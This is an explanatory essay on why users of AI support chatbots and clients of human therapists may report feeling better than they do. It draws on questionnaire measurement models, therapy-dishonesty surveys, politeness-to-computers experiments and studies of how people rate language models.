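# Users reporting improvement to please or reassure an AI support system

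## How a report of feeling better can differ from feeling better

Many people now talk about their distress with therapy apps, companion chatbots that play a friend or partner, or general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Any chatbot that people use in this way is an AI support system. Its makers and the researchers who study it mostly judge whether it helped by asking the user. A user's own statement of how they feel is called a self-report, and it can be a rating, a questionnaire answer or a remark in conversation. Some users report feeling better when they do not.

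Suppose a woman opens a chatbot at one in the morning after a quarrel with her sister. For twenty minutes it offers sympathy, leads her through a breathing exercise and suggests writing a letter. Then it asks, "Do you feel better?" She doesn't feel much better. But the chatbot has seemed patient with her, it is late, and answering "no" would probably lead to another breathing exercise. She types "yes, thank you" and closes the app, and the conversation is logged as a success.

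A user who tells an AI support system she feels better, knowing that she doesn't, is masking, which means reporting less distress than one feels, whatever the motive. Surveys of therapy clients show that people also do this with human therapists.

Companies rely on evidence of this kind. In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that people's sentiment typically becomes more positive during supportive conversations with it. Anthropic measured the sentiment that users expressed in their messages, so the woman with the sister would probably have counted as a positive shift. Miles McCain, one of the company's researchers, cautioned in Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) that "we can't claim that these shifts represent lasting emotional benefits."

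There is no obviously better way to learn whether users feel better than to ask them. In *The Self-Report Method*, a guide for personality researchers, Paulhus and Vazire point out that people have access to thoughts and feelings that no observer can see, and they list well-being among the things best measured by asking. So the practical problem is to work out what influences the answer besides how the user feels.

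### What a score contains

The PHQ-9 is a common way of asking. It is a depression questionnaire that was tested on 6,000 patients in American clinics (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, *The PHQ-9*, 2001). The patient marks how often each of nine symptoms of depression has occurred over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The total ranges from 0 to 27, and a higher total means worse depression.

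A simple model splits any such score into parts:

R = D − m + e

R is the reported score, D the distress the person feels, m the amount of masking and e the noise, such as a misread item or a bad hour. All four are in points on the same scale. If a person exaggerates their distress, m is negative. With one report before the help (0) and one after it (1), subtraction gives:

R₀ − R₁ = (D₀ − D₁) + (m₁ − m₀) + (e₀ − e₁)

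The left side is reported improvement. True improvement is only the first bracket on the right.

If someone understates their symptoms by the same amount every time, the change between their scores is still correct. A man who always takes four points off, and whose true score falls from 16 to 12, reports 12 and then 8, which is still a drop of four points. But both of his reported scores are too low, and that can matter more. Kroenke and colleagues found that a score of 10 or more picked out 88% of the patients with major depression, and many services use 10 as a cutoff. An app that sent people at or above the cutoff to a human clinician would miss this man at the second reading, when his true score was still 12.

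Reported distress can fall without real improvement only if masking changes, and a change in masking can also hide real improvement. If someone is guarded at first (m₀ = 5) and candid a month later (m₁ = 0), their reported distress rises from 11 to 12 while their true distress falls from 16 to 12.

In practice, masking is not perfectly constant. Scores cannot go below zero, so a person has less distress to hide as they recover. Another person may habitually admit to only about 70% of what they feel. If their distress halves from 16 to 8, the reported fall is 5.6 points instead of 8, so masking makes the help look less effective than it was.

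Paulhus and Vazire call a slant in a person's answers a response style if it is consistent across time and settings, and a response set if a particular situation brings it on. Their example of a response set is a job applicant who exaggerates her credentials for one post. A before-and-after comparison tends to cancel out a response style because it affects both readings, but a response set that appears only at the second reading is counted as part of the change.

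### One point of improvement that looks like six

Take a user who starts out honest, with a true score of 16 and a reported score of 16. Four weeks later her true score is 15. By now she would like the chatbot to have worked, and on five of the nine items she marks one step lower than the truth, "several days" where "more than half the days" would be right. Her reported score is 10. Leaving noise aside:

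16 − 10 = (16 − 15) + (5 − 0) = 6

She has improved by one point but reported an improvement of six. In the severity bands that Kroenke and colleagues proposed, she seems to have moved from moderately severe depression (15 to 19) to moderate (10 to 14), but she is still in the higher band.

The change in her reported score passes most of the thresholds clinicians use to decide whether a change means anything. The most familiar threshold is five points, which *Monitoring depression treatment outcomes with the patient health questionnaire-9* gave as the minimal clinically important difference for one person. The newest and largest analysis, *Minimal detectable change of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9, Patient Health Questionnaire-8* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), pooled 94 studies with 42,548 participants. It found that the smallest change that can be distinguished from measurement error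 with 95% confidence is 5.72 points, or six in practice. *How much change is enough?* (2020), a study of patients in British primary care, found that a fall of about 20% is a useful guide for people with moderately severe symptoms.

| Yardstick | What it requires | Reported fall (16 to 10) | True fall (16 to 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically important difference in *Monitoring depression treatment outcomes with the patient health questionnaire-9* | 5 points | passes | fails |
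| Detectable change in Wang and colleagues | 5.72 points | passes | fails |
| Reliable change in England's NHS Talking Therapies program | 6 points | passes | fails |
| Differences that patients themselves noticed, in two British studies | 1.7 to 3.7 points | passes | fails |
| Guide in *How much change is enough?* | about 20% | passes (38%) | fails (6%) |
| Response to treatment, US National Committee for Quality Assurance | 50% | fails | fails |

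Her change in score passes the thresholds because most of them are meant to rule out noise. Wang and colleagues calculate theirs as 1.96 × √2 × SEM, where SEM, the standard error of measurement, is the typical size of the noise in a single score. The √2 accounts for the noise in both scores being compared. In the model's terms, this tests whether a change is too big to be e₀ − e₁, but it doesn't test m₁ − m₀. The five-point threshold has the same limitation because it is two standard errors of measurement. Wang and colleagues also estimate the noise from how well the nine answers agree with one another, and a user who shades her answers evenly may not change that agreement.

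The smaller, patient-based figures come from comparing changes in score with patients' own judgment of whether they had improved. That judgment is also a self-report, so a patient who masks on the questionnaire may well mask there too.

A stricter threshold would no longer count this user as improved. Wang and colleagues excluded people who were seeking mental healthcare, and found that the detectable change rises by 0.40 points for every additional 10% of a group that has major depression. Six points may therefore be too low for people who turn to a chatbot in distress. But a user could still reach a threshold of seven by masking one more point of symptoms.

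### Why an answer drifts toward "better"

Three bodies of research explain why people might give an answer that differs somewhat from what they feel. All three began long before chatbots, with studies of people answering other people's questions or filling in forms.

Social desirability is psychologists' term for the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Delroy Paulhus divided it into impression management, which is deliberate and includes exaggeration, faking and lying, and self-deception, in which people believe their own favorable answers. An experiment in his 1984 paper, *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*, compared answers given anonymously with answers given in public. Scores on the scales that best captured impression management rose the most when answers were public. This suggests that impression management depends on an audience, and it is the component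 the paper recommends controlling for.

Self-deception doesn't fit easily into the model. A user who has convinced herself she is fine reports what she believes she feels, so asking her more privately would not change her answer. Self-deception can also be hard to distinguish from deliberate impression management in practice. Paulhus later divided both by content, as Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding* describes, into agentic claims (roughly, being strong and capable) and communal ones (being a good and agreeable person). A chatbot user who says "I'm coping" is making an agentic claim, while "you've been so helpful" is closer to a communal one.

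Demand characteristics are cues that tell people what result the asker hopes for. The idea comes from Orne (1962), *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, which begins with how readily subjects cooperate with experimenters. When Martin Orne's group asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favor, they asked "Why?", but others asked to do the same as part of an experiment asked "Where?" In another test, subjects received some 2,000 sheets of random digits to add up, with 224 additions on each sheet. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the subjects did. These were informal trials with three or four people in a group, but Orne's explanation has lasted: subjects want to be a "good subject," so they work out what the study is meant to show and help it along, largely without being aware of it.

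Orne wrote that when a test is given twice with a treatment in between, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected." This applies to nearly every wellness app, since asking users to rate their mood at the start and end of a chat creates the same expectation.

Orne also suspected that very obvious cues backfire, because subjects who notice what the experimenter wants make a special effort to be honest. "Do you feel better?" is a very obvious cue, but I would not count on it to make users candid. Orne's students resisted giving the expected answer because they cared about science and thought a false answer would mislead researchers. A tired person talking to a chatbot at one in the morning doesn't have that reason to answer accurately.

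*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers manipulated cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved answers toward the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, though the effect varied a lot. In the sample of Wang and colleagues, where the standard deviation of PHQ-9 scores was 5.24, that would be about 1.1 points. The conversion is rough because the studies were psychology experiments of many kinds, not depression treatment. Still, it suggests that five points of masking would be a lot for an average user. Some users could still mask by that much. If one in five did and the rest did not mask at all, the average would be one point.

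The last of the three concerns the other party's feelings. In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) looked for the principles behind polite speech in different languages and cultures. Their central notion is face, which they took from the sociologist Erving Goffman. eLanguages' *Social interaction and face* explains that it is close to the everyday idea of saving or losing face. *Cut-Ups* (2002), a conference paper, quotes their definitions of its two sides, positive face as the desire "to be approved of" and negative face as the desire "to be unimpeded in one's actions."

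Some remarks threaten face whatever the speaker intends. Hong Kong Polytechnic University gives the example of telling a friend that the story they wrote is bad, which hurts their positive face. "No, that didn't help" does the same to a helper. Being asked whether something helped also puts pressure on the person answering, since refusing a direct request is harder than not doing something nobody asked for. Answering "Yes, thank you" protects the helper's face and relieves that pressure. *Politeness theory and relational work* (Locher and Watts, 2005) argues that Brown and Levinson's theory is really about softening threats to face in general, and that politeness is a much smaller part of how people handle face, since speakers decide what counts as polite and analysts can't predict it. That may be right, but explaining a false "yes" only requires that people soften threats to face. Whether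 a chatbot has any face to protect is a separate question.

### Other reasons a score can fall

Masking is only one of the ways help can look better than it is. Lilienfeld and colleagues listed 26 reasons why useless and even harmful psychotherapies can seem to work, and sorted them into three groups. Masking belongs in the first group, in which people perceive a change that has not happened. In the second, the change is real but came from outside the therapy. In the third, the therapy produced a real change, but through something most treatments share, such as attention or hope, rather than through its particular method.

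Natural recovery is improvement caused by something other than the chatbot. If a quarrel ends and the user's distress (D) falls, she is telling the truth when she reports feeling better, but crediting the chatbot would be a mistake.

Regression to the mean is less intuitive. People tend to seek help when they are at their worst, and an unusually bad score is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one. Some of the drop is real fluctuation in D and some is noise in the first score. The noise alone can matter. Kroenke and colleagues had patients fill in the PHQ-9 and then answer it again by telephone within 48 hours. The two scores correlated at 0.84, and the average was about 5 both times. Based on those figures, a patient from that group who first scored 16 would be expected to score about 14 the second time, a drop of nearly two points within two days and without treatment. The drop would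 be smaller in a group that was more distressed on average.

A user's standards can also change. After a month of reading about severe depression, someone may decide that their own bad nights hardly count, and mark "several days" for what they used to mark as "more than half the days." This is not masking, because they are not hiding anything. In the model, this change has to be included in e, which is then no longer random.

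A comparison group takes care of natural recovery and of regression to the mean, since people who never used the chatbot recover and regress as well. It does not necessarily take care of masking. *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction* (2019) gives the general rule: error in an outcome biases the estimated average effect only if the error differs with the intervention. Applied to masking, that becomes:

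estimated effect = true effect + (growth in masking among users − growth in masking in the comparison group)

People on a waiting list have no chatbot to please or reassure. If using one gives people a reason to mask their problems, a trial comparing the two groups will overstate the benefit, even if it is perfectly randomized. *Robust Designs for Prospective Randomized Trials Surveying Sensitive Topics* (2021) works out a more general version, in which the bias depends on how people's reporting habits combine with the treatment's effect on them. For example, two people can respond identically to a treatment but look quite different in the data if one always hides a problem and the other always admits to it.

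What matters about a motive for masking, then, is when it starts to operate. These are the main candidates:

- Politeness. It needs some help to be polite about, so it is weak at the first reading and stronger at the second.
- Looking well. A person who wants to seem strong probably wants it at both readings, in which case much of it cancels.
- Getting out. "Yes" ends the conversation, or heads off a response the user does not want, and this motive is strongest just when the closing question arrives.
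- Protecting a bond. A user who has come to feel that a companion chatbot cares may not want to burden it, and such a feeling takes time to grow.
- Helping a study succeed. This one can work at both ends, if a volunteer overstates their distress at the start (a negative m₀) and understates it at the finish.

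## What therapy clients hide from human therapists

Most of what researchers know about these motives comes from clients of human therapists. Matthew Blanchard and Barry Farber of Columbia University published the best-known survey in 2016. They showed 547 adult therapy clients in the United States an online list of 58 topics and asked them to select every topic they had ever lied about to a therapist. Clients also rated how far they had misrepresented the truth, from "a tiny bit" to "totally or extremely" (Love, 2019, *Sex, Dishonesty, and Psychotherapy*).

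Ninety-three percent of clients had lied about at least one topic. This often-quoted figure is unsurprising, since there were 58 topics and no time limit. The figures for particular lies matter more here. The most common lie, which 54% of clients admitted, was about how bad they felt, and 39% had lied about the severity of their symptoms, according to Refinery29's *We're Lying & Keeping Secrets From Our Therapists*, an article on the book that Blanchard, Love and Farber later wrote about the research. Love describes the most common lie as downplaying how much one is suffering, which is masking. SimplePractice, a company that sells software to therapists, reports that 29% had pretended to find therapy more effective than they did. The same share had pretended to like their therapist's comments or suggestions.

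A client can pretend that therapy works without masking her symptoms. She might praise the sessions and still fill in a depression questionnaire honestly. But if she has told her therapist for two months that the sessions help, she has a reason to make her scores match what she said.

The survey counted anyone who had ever told a given lie, so the 54% includes people who did it once, years ago. A second survey by the same group asked 798 clients about ongoing dishonesty on 33 topics. Refinery29 reports that 84% were lying about or avoiding at least one topic, and 20% were regularly dishonest about their reactions to what their therapist said.

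Surveys of lying also rely on self-report, so some respondents will have admitted to fewer lies than they told. But people who volunteer for a long questionnaire about secrets in therapy may keep more secrets than the average client. I would treat the 54% as good evidence that masking in therapy is common, but poor evidence of how many points it takes off a typical score.

### Sparing the therapist

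Blanchard and Farber also asked clients why they lied. For 106 lies about therapy or the therapist, the most common motive was politeness. *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy* (Blanchard, 2017) reports that clients told 42% of these lies to avoid upsetting the therapist and 33% to avoid the therapist's disapproval. But clients attributed 325 lies on other topics mostly to discomfort and embarrassment. *Therapist Dishonesty and Its Association With Levels of Clinical Experience* (Jackson, Crumb and Farber, 2018) attributes client lying largely to shame or embarrassment, which is a fair description of lies in general but a poor one of lies about whether therapy is working. A false answer to "Do you feel better?" belongs to both categories, because it is about the client's state and, implicitly, the therapist's work.

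The psychologist David Rennie had already described similar behavior, which he called client deference. In Love's summary, the clients Rennie described held things back because they saw the therapist as a real person whose feelings they could hurt, and because they thought it wasn't their place to challenge an expert or feared that doing so would damage the relationship. The first reason resembles Brown and Levinson's account of protecting another person's face, while the second depends on rank. A client who finds a breathing exercise useless might call it helpful for either reason, and the therapist would hear the same words. Love also cites several studies in which clients kept a secret because it would have revealed how little progress they had made.

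The therapist's race also seems to matter. In the 547-client survey, people whose therapist was of a different race lied about an average of 1.7 more topics, though the therapist's gender made no difference. Therapists are sometimes dishonest too. When Jackson and colleagues surveyed 271 of them, frustration or disappointment with a client was among the things they were most often dishonest about. When therapy stalls, the client and therapist can therefore both be hiding their disappointment out of politeness.

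Clients give much the same reasons when there is no researcher asking questions or to please. Roske, Ragnini and colleagues (2026), in *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, collected 98 popular TikTok videos about lying to therapists and doctors, with more than 73 million views in total. Ninety of the videos gave a motive. In 31, the creators treated honesty as something that gets punished, usually with psychiatric hospitalization. In 28, they were managing other people's feelings or impressions, and five of those videos mentioned a fear of upsetting the therapist. When one creator's therapist cried at her story, the creator immediately felt guilty and stopped talking. The researchers found the videos by searching for phrases such as "lying to my therapist," so the sample can't show how common any of this is, and people also perform on TikTok.

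### Hello and goodbye

Psychotherapy researchers use the term "hello-goodbye effect" for clients' tendency to exaggerate their distress when they start therapy and play it down when they leave. A client may want to show at first that she deserves a place, and later to thank the therapist or feel that the months were well spent.

Both distortions push reported improvement up. Exaggeration at intake makes the first masking term, m₀, negative and understatement at the end makes m₁ positive, so both add to m₁ − m₀. Take a client whose true PHQ-9 score falls from 14 to 12. She adds three points at intake (m₀ = −3) and takes off two at the end (m₁ = 2), so she reports 17 and then 10:

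17 − 10 = (14 − 12) + (2 − (−3)) = 7

Neither distortion is large, but together they make a two-point improvement look like a seven-point one, which is enough to count as reliable change in England's NHS Talking Therapies program.

Some evidence supports the "hello" half. Låver, McAleavey and colleagues (2026), in *Deterioration in mental health*, note that patients use questionnaires for purposes other than describing their symptoms, including making sure they get the services they want. But plenty of clients understate their problems. Blanchard cites a study of 355 clients at a college counseling center in which 13.8% denied suicidal thoughts on the intake form and then admitted them to a counselor. Some people have learned to present themselves as well-adjusted whatever happens, a pattern known as illusory mental health. McLeod, Stänicke and colleagues (2024), in *How do we know whether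 treatment has failed?*, point out that such clients may score low on symptom measures at first and higher as therapy helps them open up, so successful treatment looks like decline.

The error in a client's first score, m₀, can therefore go in either direction, probably depending on what the client gains from a high score. A clinic with a waiting list gives people a reason to exaggerate their symptoms. Most chatbots accept anyone who opens the app, so the "hello" effect (exaggerating symptoms at the start) should be weaker there, but the "goodbye" effect (understating them at the end) should not change.

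### Scores that disagree with interviews

Clients' interviews sometimes disagree with their questionnaire scores, as we would expect if clients distort the scores. Researchers call such cases paradoxical outcomes. McLeod and colleagues studied 50 pupils aged 13 to 16 who had received up to ten weeks of counseling at school in England. The pupils filled in a ten-item distress questionnaire before and after the counseling, then discussed it with an interviewer. Three raters read the transcripts and scored how helpful the counseling sounded, from 1 to 10.

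The helpfulness ratings had no significant association with the change in distress scores. Among pupils whose scores had reliably improved, 38% were below the median for helpfulness, while 47% of the other pupils were at or above it. If the two measures were unrelated, about half of each group would fall on either side of the median, so these results are not far from what chance would produce.

Some of the pupils with better scores and lukewarm interviews may have been masking distress on the form, but the mismatch doesn't prove it. The raters judged helpfulness, not distress, and a pupil can feel much better because a bullying classmate moved away and still have found the counseling useless. Interview answers can also be skewed. McLeod and colleagues acknowledge that clients may feel pressure to praise the therapy, particularly if they think the interviewer has some stake in it. The helpfulness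 ratings were more closely related to the pupils' ratings of their relationship with the counselor, which could mean that pupils were being loyal to a counselor they liked or that good relationships are what helps. An interview therefore can't be used as the standard for judging whether a questionnaire was answered honestly.

### Hiding more when things get worse

Låver and colleagues interviewed 15 outpatients in western Norway about their experiences of deteriorating mental health. Many described hiding or minimizing their distress and underreporting their symptoms at those times. Some wanted to spare their families or avoid being fussed over. For others it was a habit from childhood. One woman said she trusted her therapist and had never meant to deceive anyone, but added, "I've tried to convince myself that things are better than they really are."

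Two of the patients had opposite experiences with the questionnaires their clinics used to track progress. One woman told the interviewer that, according to her scores, she was getting better. She later admitted that she skipped the form when she felt particularly bad because she was afraid of what her answers might reveal. A man who usually hid his symptoms in conversation found it easier to be honest on the form.

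Skipped forms can distort an average even if every completed one is accurate. Suppose someone's true scores over four weeks are 10, 11, 19 and 10, and she skips the third week. Her true average is 12.5, but her recorded average is 10.3, and the third week's crisis is missing from her record.

Fifteen people remembering their worst periods can't establish that masking rises steadily with distress. Research on suicidal thoughts, where distress is often severe, gives the idea some support. *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (Psychiatric News, 2021) describes an analysis in which roughly half of people with such thoughts denied them when a health professional or researcher asked. In Blanchard and Farber's survey, 31% of all clients had lied to a therapist about suicidal thoughts. But not all of this concealment comes from people in the greatest danger. In a survey Blanchard describes,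 college students who had seriously considered suicide and told nobody most often said they hadn't because they didn't think they would act on it.

If masking does grow with distress, it hides changes in both directions as well as making clients look better than they are. Suppose a man's true distress score rises from 12 to 20 while his masking rises from 1 point to 8. His reported score rises only from 11 to 12, so an eight-point decline looks like a bad day. If he later recovers to 12 and masks by only 1 point again, his reported score returns to 11, and the recovery is hidden too. In research, this could make a treatment look better or worse than it is. For the man himself, the hidden decline is more dangerous, because nothing in his scores would prompt anyone to act.

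The most important answer on the PHQ-9 can also be false without changing the total much. Only one of the nine items covers thoughts of death or self-harm, so someone who answers the other eight honestly but marks "not at all" for that one lowers the total by at most three points.

### What therapists notice

Låver and colleagues cite an estimate that 5% to 10% of patients get worse during treatment. Therapists probably miss much of this decline when patients hide it, but the evidence is only suggestive. The bookseller Woodslane advertises a training video by Farber by saying that therapists tend not to detect clients' secrets and lies as they occur, but this is sales copy, and it concerns lies rather than decline. In nine of the TikTok videos, creators described faking improvement that their therapist took for progress, and Roske and colleagues note that such pretending often led to fewer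 sessions or an early end to treatment. One creator, whose therapist had praised her progress, captioned her video "was hoping you would see right through me." Clients whose therapists did see through them may have had less reason to post, so the videos may overrepresent cases that therapists missed.

Even when therapists notice a client getting worse, they may read it as a good sign. Studies that Låver and colleagues review found that many therapists regard worsening symptoms as a natural part of treatment, and some think clients have to feel worse before they can move forward. That is sometimes true, for instance when treatment involves facing something frightening. Many clinics give patients regular questionnaires, partly to catch what therapists overlook. These can help with clients like the man who was more honest on paper, but not with those who leave them blank, as the woman did.

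### Which motives need a human listener

Some clients hide things because they fear what the therapist will do, rather than out of concern for how the therapist will feel. Blanchard asked 107 clients why they had concealed suicidal thoughts, and nearly three-quarters named practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalization. *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, a study of 66 such clients, found that 70% named practical consequences and that shame was a secondary concern. Nearly half of Blanchard's respondents said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced or controlled. A warm therapist who is hard to shock might still not get the truth from them.

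Whether each motive would carry over to a chatbot depends on what it requires of the listener:

| Motive for masking | What it requires | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Being polite, sparing the therapist's feelings | A listener who could be hurt | Applies if the user responds to the chatbot as if it could be |
| Avoiding disapproval | A listener who could think less of the client | Applies if the user feels judged, or expects a person to read the chat |
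| Avoiding hospital, medication or parents finding out | A listener who can act or tell others | Applies if the user thinks the company could alert someone |
| Keeping one topic from taking over the session | A listener that reacts to what the client says | Applies |
| Shame about the symptom | Sometimes a witness, sometimes nobody | Applies at least in part |
| Habit, or convincing oneself | Nobody | Applies |

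The right-hand column is inference, since all of these clients were hiding things from people. Shame is the hardest motive to classify. Blanchard notes that shame is difficult to separate from fear of judgment in a therapist's office, because the therapist is usually the only other person there. A client who is ashamed of her thoughts may find them easier to type than to say, but a machine has no advantage if she can't bear to admit them to herself.

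## Politeness toward a machine that asks about its own performance

The politeness effect is people's tendency to give a more favorable answer when the person or machine they are judging is also the one asking. A dinner guest will praise the meal more to the host than to a friend who asks on the way home, and a client may spare a therapist's feelings. The effect also appears with desktop computers, which few people would assume have feelings. In an experiment in the 1990s, students judged a computer's work more kindly when they gave their verdict on that same computer.

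Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, wanted to know whether the same thing happens when the host is a machine. Their first study had 30 participants, all students at Stanford University. It ran in four steps, which Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, followed closely when repeating the experiment decades later:

1. Tutoring. The computer displayed 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and the student marked how much they already knew about each. The experimenter said the computer would choose the facts from a pool of 1,000 to suit the student. In reality everyone saw the same 20.
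2. Test. The student answered 12 multiple-choice questions, believing that each had a correct answer. This was also untrue.
3. Scoring. The computer told every student that 8 of their 12 answers were right. It also displayed praise for its own teaching, with lines such as "this computer performed extremely well."
4. Evaluation. The student rated how well adjectives such as "helpful," "competent" and "warm" described the session. A third of the students did this on the same computer, a third on an identical computer in another room and a third on paper.

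The computer's self-praise made it clear which answer would be polite. The researchers avoided other social cues as far as they could. The screen showed no faces, the computer made no sound, and its messages used "this computer" instead of "I."

Every student had received the same lesson and the same score, so the groups should have held much the same opinions. The average rating was 5.6 out of 10 when students answered on the computer that had taught them and 4.5 when they answered on an identical one next door. Ratings on paper were also lower than those given on the teaching computer. Nass and his co-authors found the same pattern in a second study with 30 people and computers that spoke.

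Answers given on the same computer also varied less, which the researchers took as a further sign of politeness. People who are being polite give the answer they think they ought to give, so their answers differ less than their honest opinions do. Suppose five students privately rate a tutor 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, for an average of 5. If the two least impressed students say 5 to be polite, the average rises to 5.6 and the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are, falls from 1.4 to 0.8.

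The narrower spread is weaker evidence of politeness than the higher average. If every student had added one point out of politeness, the spread would not have changed, and bored students who all picked the middle of the scale would also have produced a narrow spread. But if politeness mostly raises low ratings, that is a problem for anyone who judges an AI support system by its users' reports, because it changes the answers of the people the system failed.

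The experiment became a standard example of the broader "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) wrote, "All people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media." They argued that people commonly confuse media with real life, and not only when they are young, inexperienced or distracted. In their account, the human brain evolved in a world where only living creatures behaved socially, so a machine that gives similar signals triggers the same responses.

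Users can be polite to a computer that asks about its own performance without believing it has feelings. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that politeness effects appeared even in users who explicitly denied that computers warranted social treatment. If that is right, users' own reports won't reveal whether they are being polite to a chatbot.

### The same experiment thirty years later

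If politeness toward machines is as old as the human species, it should not have changed in thirty years. Heyselaar tested this in 2022 with 132 people from a Dutch university's participant pool, using the original scripts but leaving out the paper questionnaire.

| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| People compared | 20 | 132 |
| Average rating on the same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Average rating on a different computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |
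| Typical spread on the same computer | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Typical spread on a different computer | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The difference between the two computers had disappeared, which Heyselaar attributes mainly to the novelty wearing off. The original students used computers daily, but mostly for email and word processing, and a machine that commented on their performance was strange to them. On this view, people treat a technology socially while it is new and then stop. Heyselaar expects the same with today's chatbots.

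Heyselaar also offers an explanation that is consistent with the theory. People now tend to assume that all computers are connected, so participants may have thought the first computer could access what they entered on the second, and been polite on both.

The averages give some support to this second explanation. The rating on the different computer rose to 5.7, as it would if people were now being polite everywhere, rather than the rating on the same computer dropping toward 4.5, as it should have if politeness had worn off. But comparing levels across the two experiments is risky, because the Dutch participants may just have enjoyed the quiz more and the 4.5 comes from ten people.

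Another possible explanation is that the original result was partly luck. With ten people in each group, the 1.1-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.8. The gap is about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a social psychology experiment, and small experiments that find an effect tend to overstate it.

The replication is big enough to rule out an effect of that size for desktop computers, but not a small one. Its confidence interval extends about a third of a standard deviation in either direction. With 132 people, it could easily have missed a politeness effect of 0.21 standard deviations, the average effect of demand characteristics. Detecting an effect that small reliably would take about 700 people.

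Experiments with other machines have given mixed results. In *Media Equation Revisited*, Hoffmann, Krämer and colleagues (2009) had 63 people talk for ten minutes with Max, an animated character on a screen. People rated Max as more competent when Max asked the questions than when they filled in a paper form in the same room, facing the character. Their other ratings showed no such difference. Ratings on paper in a separate room, where politeness should have been weakest, did not differ significantly from those given directly to Max.

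A German team gave 108 people a smartphone as their tutor. Participants rated the tutor about the same whether they answered on that phone or on another one from the lab, but lower when they answered on their own phone. People may feel freer to criticize on a device they trust, or they may feel some loyalty to their own phone.

At a military university in Munich, 107 students chatted with a humanoid robot for about a minute and a half. Then the same robot, a different robot or a tablet asked them to rate the conversation. The first robot's average likability on a five-point scale was 3.05 when it asked for the ratings itself, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked, and the differences were not significant. Students reported more social presence, the sense that someone was there with them, when the first robot asked than when the tablet did, but this didn't make their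 ratings more generous. The chat was short and harmless, so they may have had little criticism to hold back.

### Cues a chatbot has and a desktop lacked

Nass later listed features that he thought would trigger polite behavior, and proposed that machines with more of them would get more of it. A present-day chatbot has most of these features, while the text-only computer in his first study had few:

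| Cue | Text-only computer in the 1990s | Chatbot built on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Fixed messages | Open conversation |
| Voice | No | Often available |
| Face | No | In some companion apps |
| Shows of emotion | No | Yes, in words |
| Responses that depend on what the user did before | Very little | Yes |
| Attention to the user | Only a claim to have chosen suitable facts | Yes |
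| Unpredictability | No | Yes |
| A role people usually fill | Tutor | Counselor, friend or partner |

The list leads to a different prediction from Heyselaar's. If novelty explains the politeness, people should become less polite to chatbots as they get used to them. If the cues explain it, politeness could last, because daily use does not make a chatbot's replies less attentive. The robot experiment is some evidence against the cues, since a talking, gesturing robot has nearly all of them, but the students had spent only ninety seconds with it. *The User-In-Context Framework* points out that the CASA experiments typically involved single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules, and that the theory was not built for systems that remember and adapt to their users.

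A small experiment with ChatGPT fits the cue account. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25 students were more polite to ChatGPT when they spoke to it than when they typed, and also rated it as more conscious. All the students came from one institution, and people may simply say "please" more often in speech than in writing.

### What users tell language models, and how

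Nobody seems to have repeated the tutoring experiment by having people talk to a present-day chatbot and then randomly assigning who asks them to rate it. The evidence on language models is therefore indirect. An online registry of replications lists only the Munich robot study under Nass and colleagues, and records it as a failure, but the registry also omits Heyselaar's replication.

The most suggestive finding comes from *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paid crowd workers to chat for 10 to 15 minutes with one of six models. A separate interviewer running on GPT-4o then asked about the experience and requested a score from 1 to 5. In the 1,206 sessions the researchers kept, the average score was 4.58. But when another model graded the workers' general comments as bad (1), mediocre (2) or good (3), the average was only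 1.97. The average score was 90% of the way from the lowest possible value to the highest, compared with 49% for the comments.

The scores and comments ranked the models differently. Llama had the highest average score, 4.71, but the second-lowest grade for general comments. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest average score but one of the best grades for comments.

Politeness toward the chatbot doesn't obviously explain the gap between the workers' generous scores and their lukewarm comments, because the chatbot didn't ask for either. The same interviewer collected both. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the rating scale, because people differ in how lenient they are and may not think hard about a number. The workers may also have been agreeable to protect their reputations, since the study admitted only people with a 99% approval rate on earlier jobs. Some of the gap may also come from the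 grading, if the model grading the comments scored a brief "it was fine" as mediocre when the worker meant it as praise.

Whatever its cause, the gap matters for AI support systems. Someone who gives a chat five stars might describe it in words as mediocre. It is unknown whether people are similarly lenient when they rate their own mood, but developers who collect only a number could not detect this.

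Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, report good ratings that are hard to interpret for another reason. They had a language model interview people in Germany about migration policy, by voice or text, and then asked them to rate the interviewer on a standard survey form. The 571 people in the final sample rated it above the midpoint for being polite, clear, motivating and impartial, yet many said they would prefer an ordinary survey next time, especially those who had typed their answers.

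Participants may have liked the interviewer but found typing tiring, as the researchers suggest. Or they may have been polite about the interviewer and answered the question about next time more frankly because it affected what they would have to do. Everyone gave their opinion on the same kind of form, so the study can't separate liking from politeness. It also lost many of the people whose opinions might have been worse. The researchers assigned 1,039 people to an interview. A problem linking records removed about a quarter of them from the analysis, but others did not finish, particularly when they had to use voice.

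In *Mind your manners*, Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025) had 1,684 people complete a series of text tasks with an AI system. Participants' politeness declined as the session went on, with a brief recovery at the start of the second task, and it declined faster than in a comparison set of conversations between humans. Politeness lasted longer when the system had a human-like avatar. Mehta and colleagues note that the experiment ran from May to July 2024 with a single unnamed model, so newer chatbots could well produce a different pattern.

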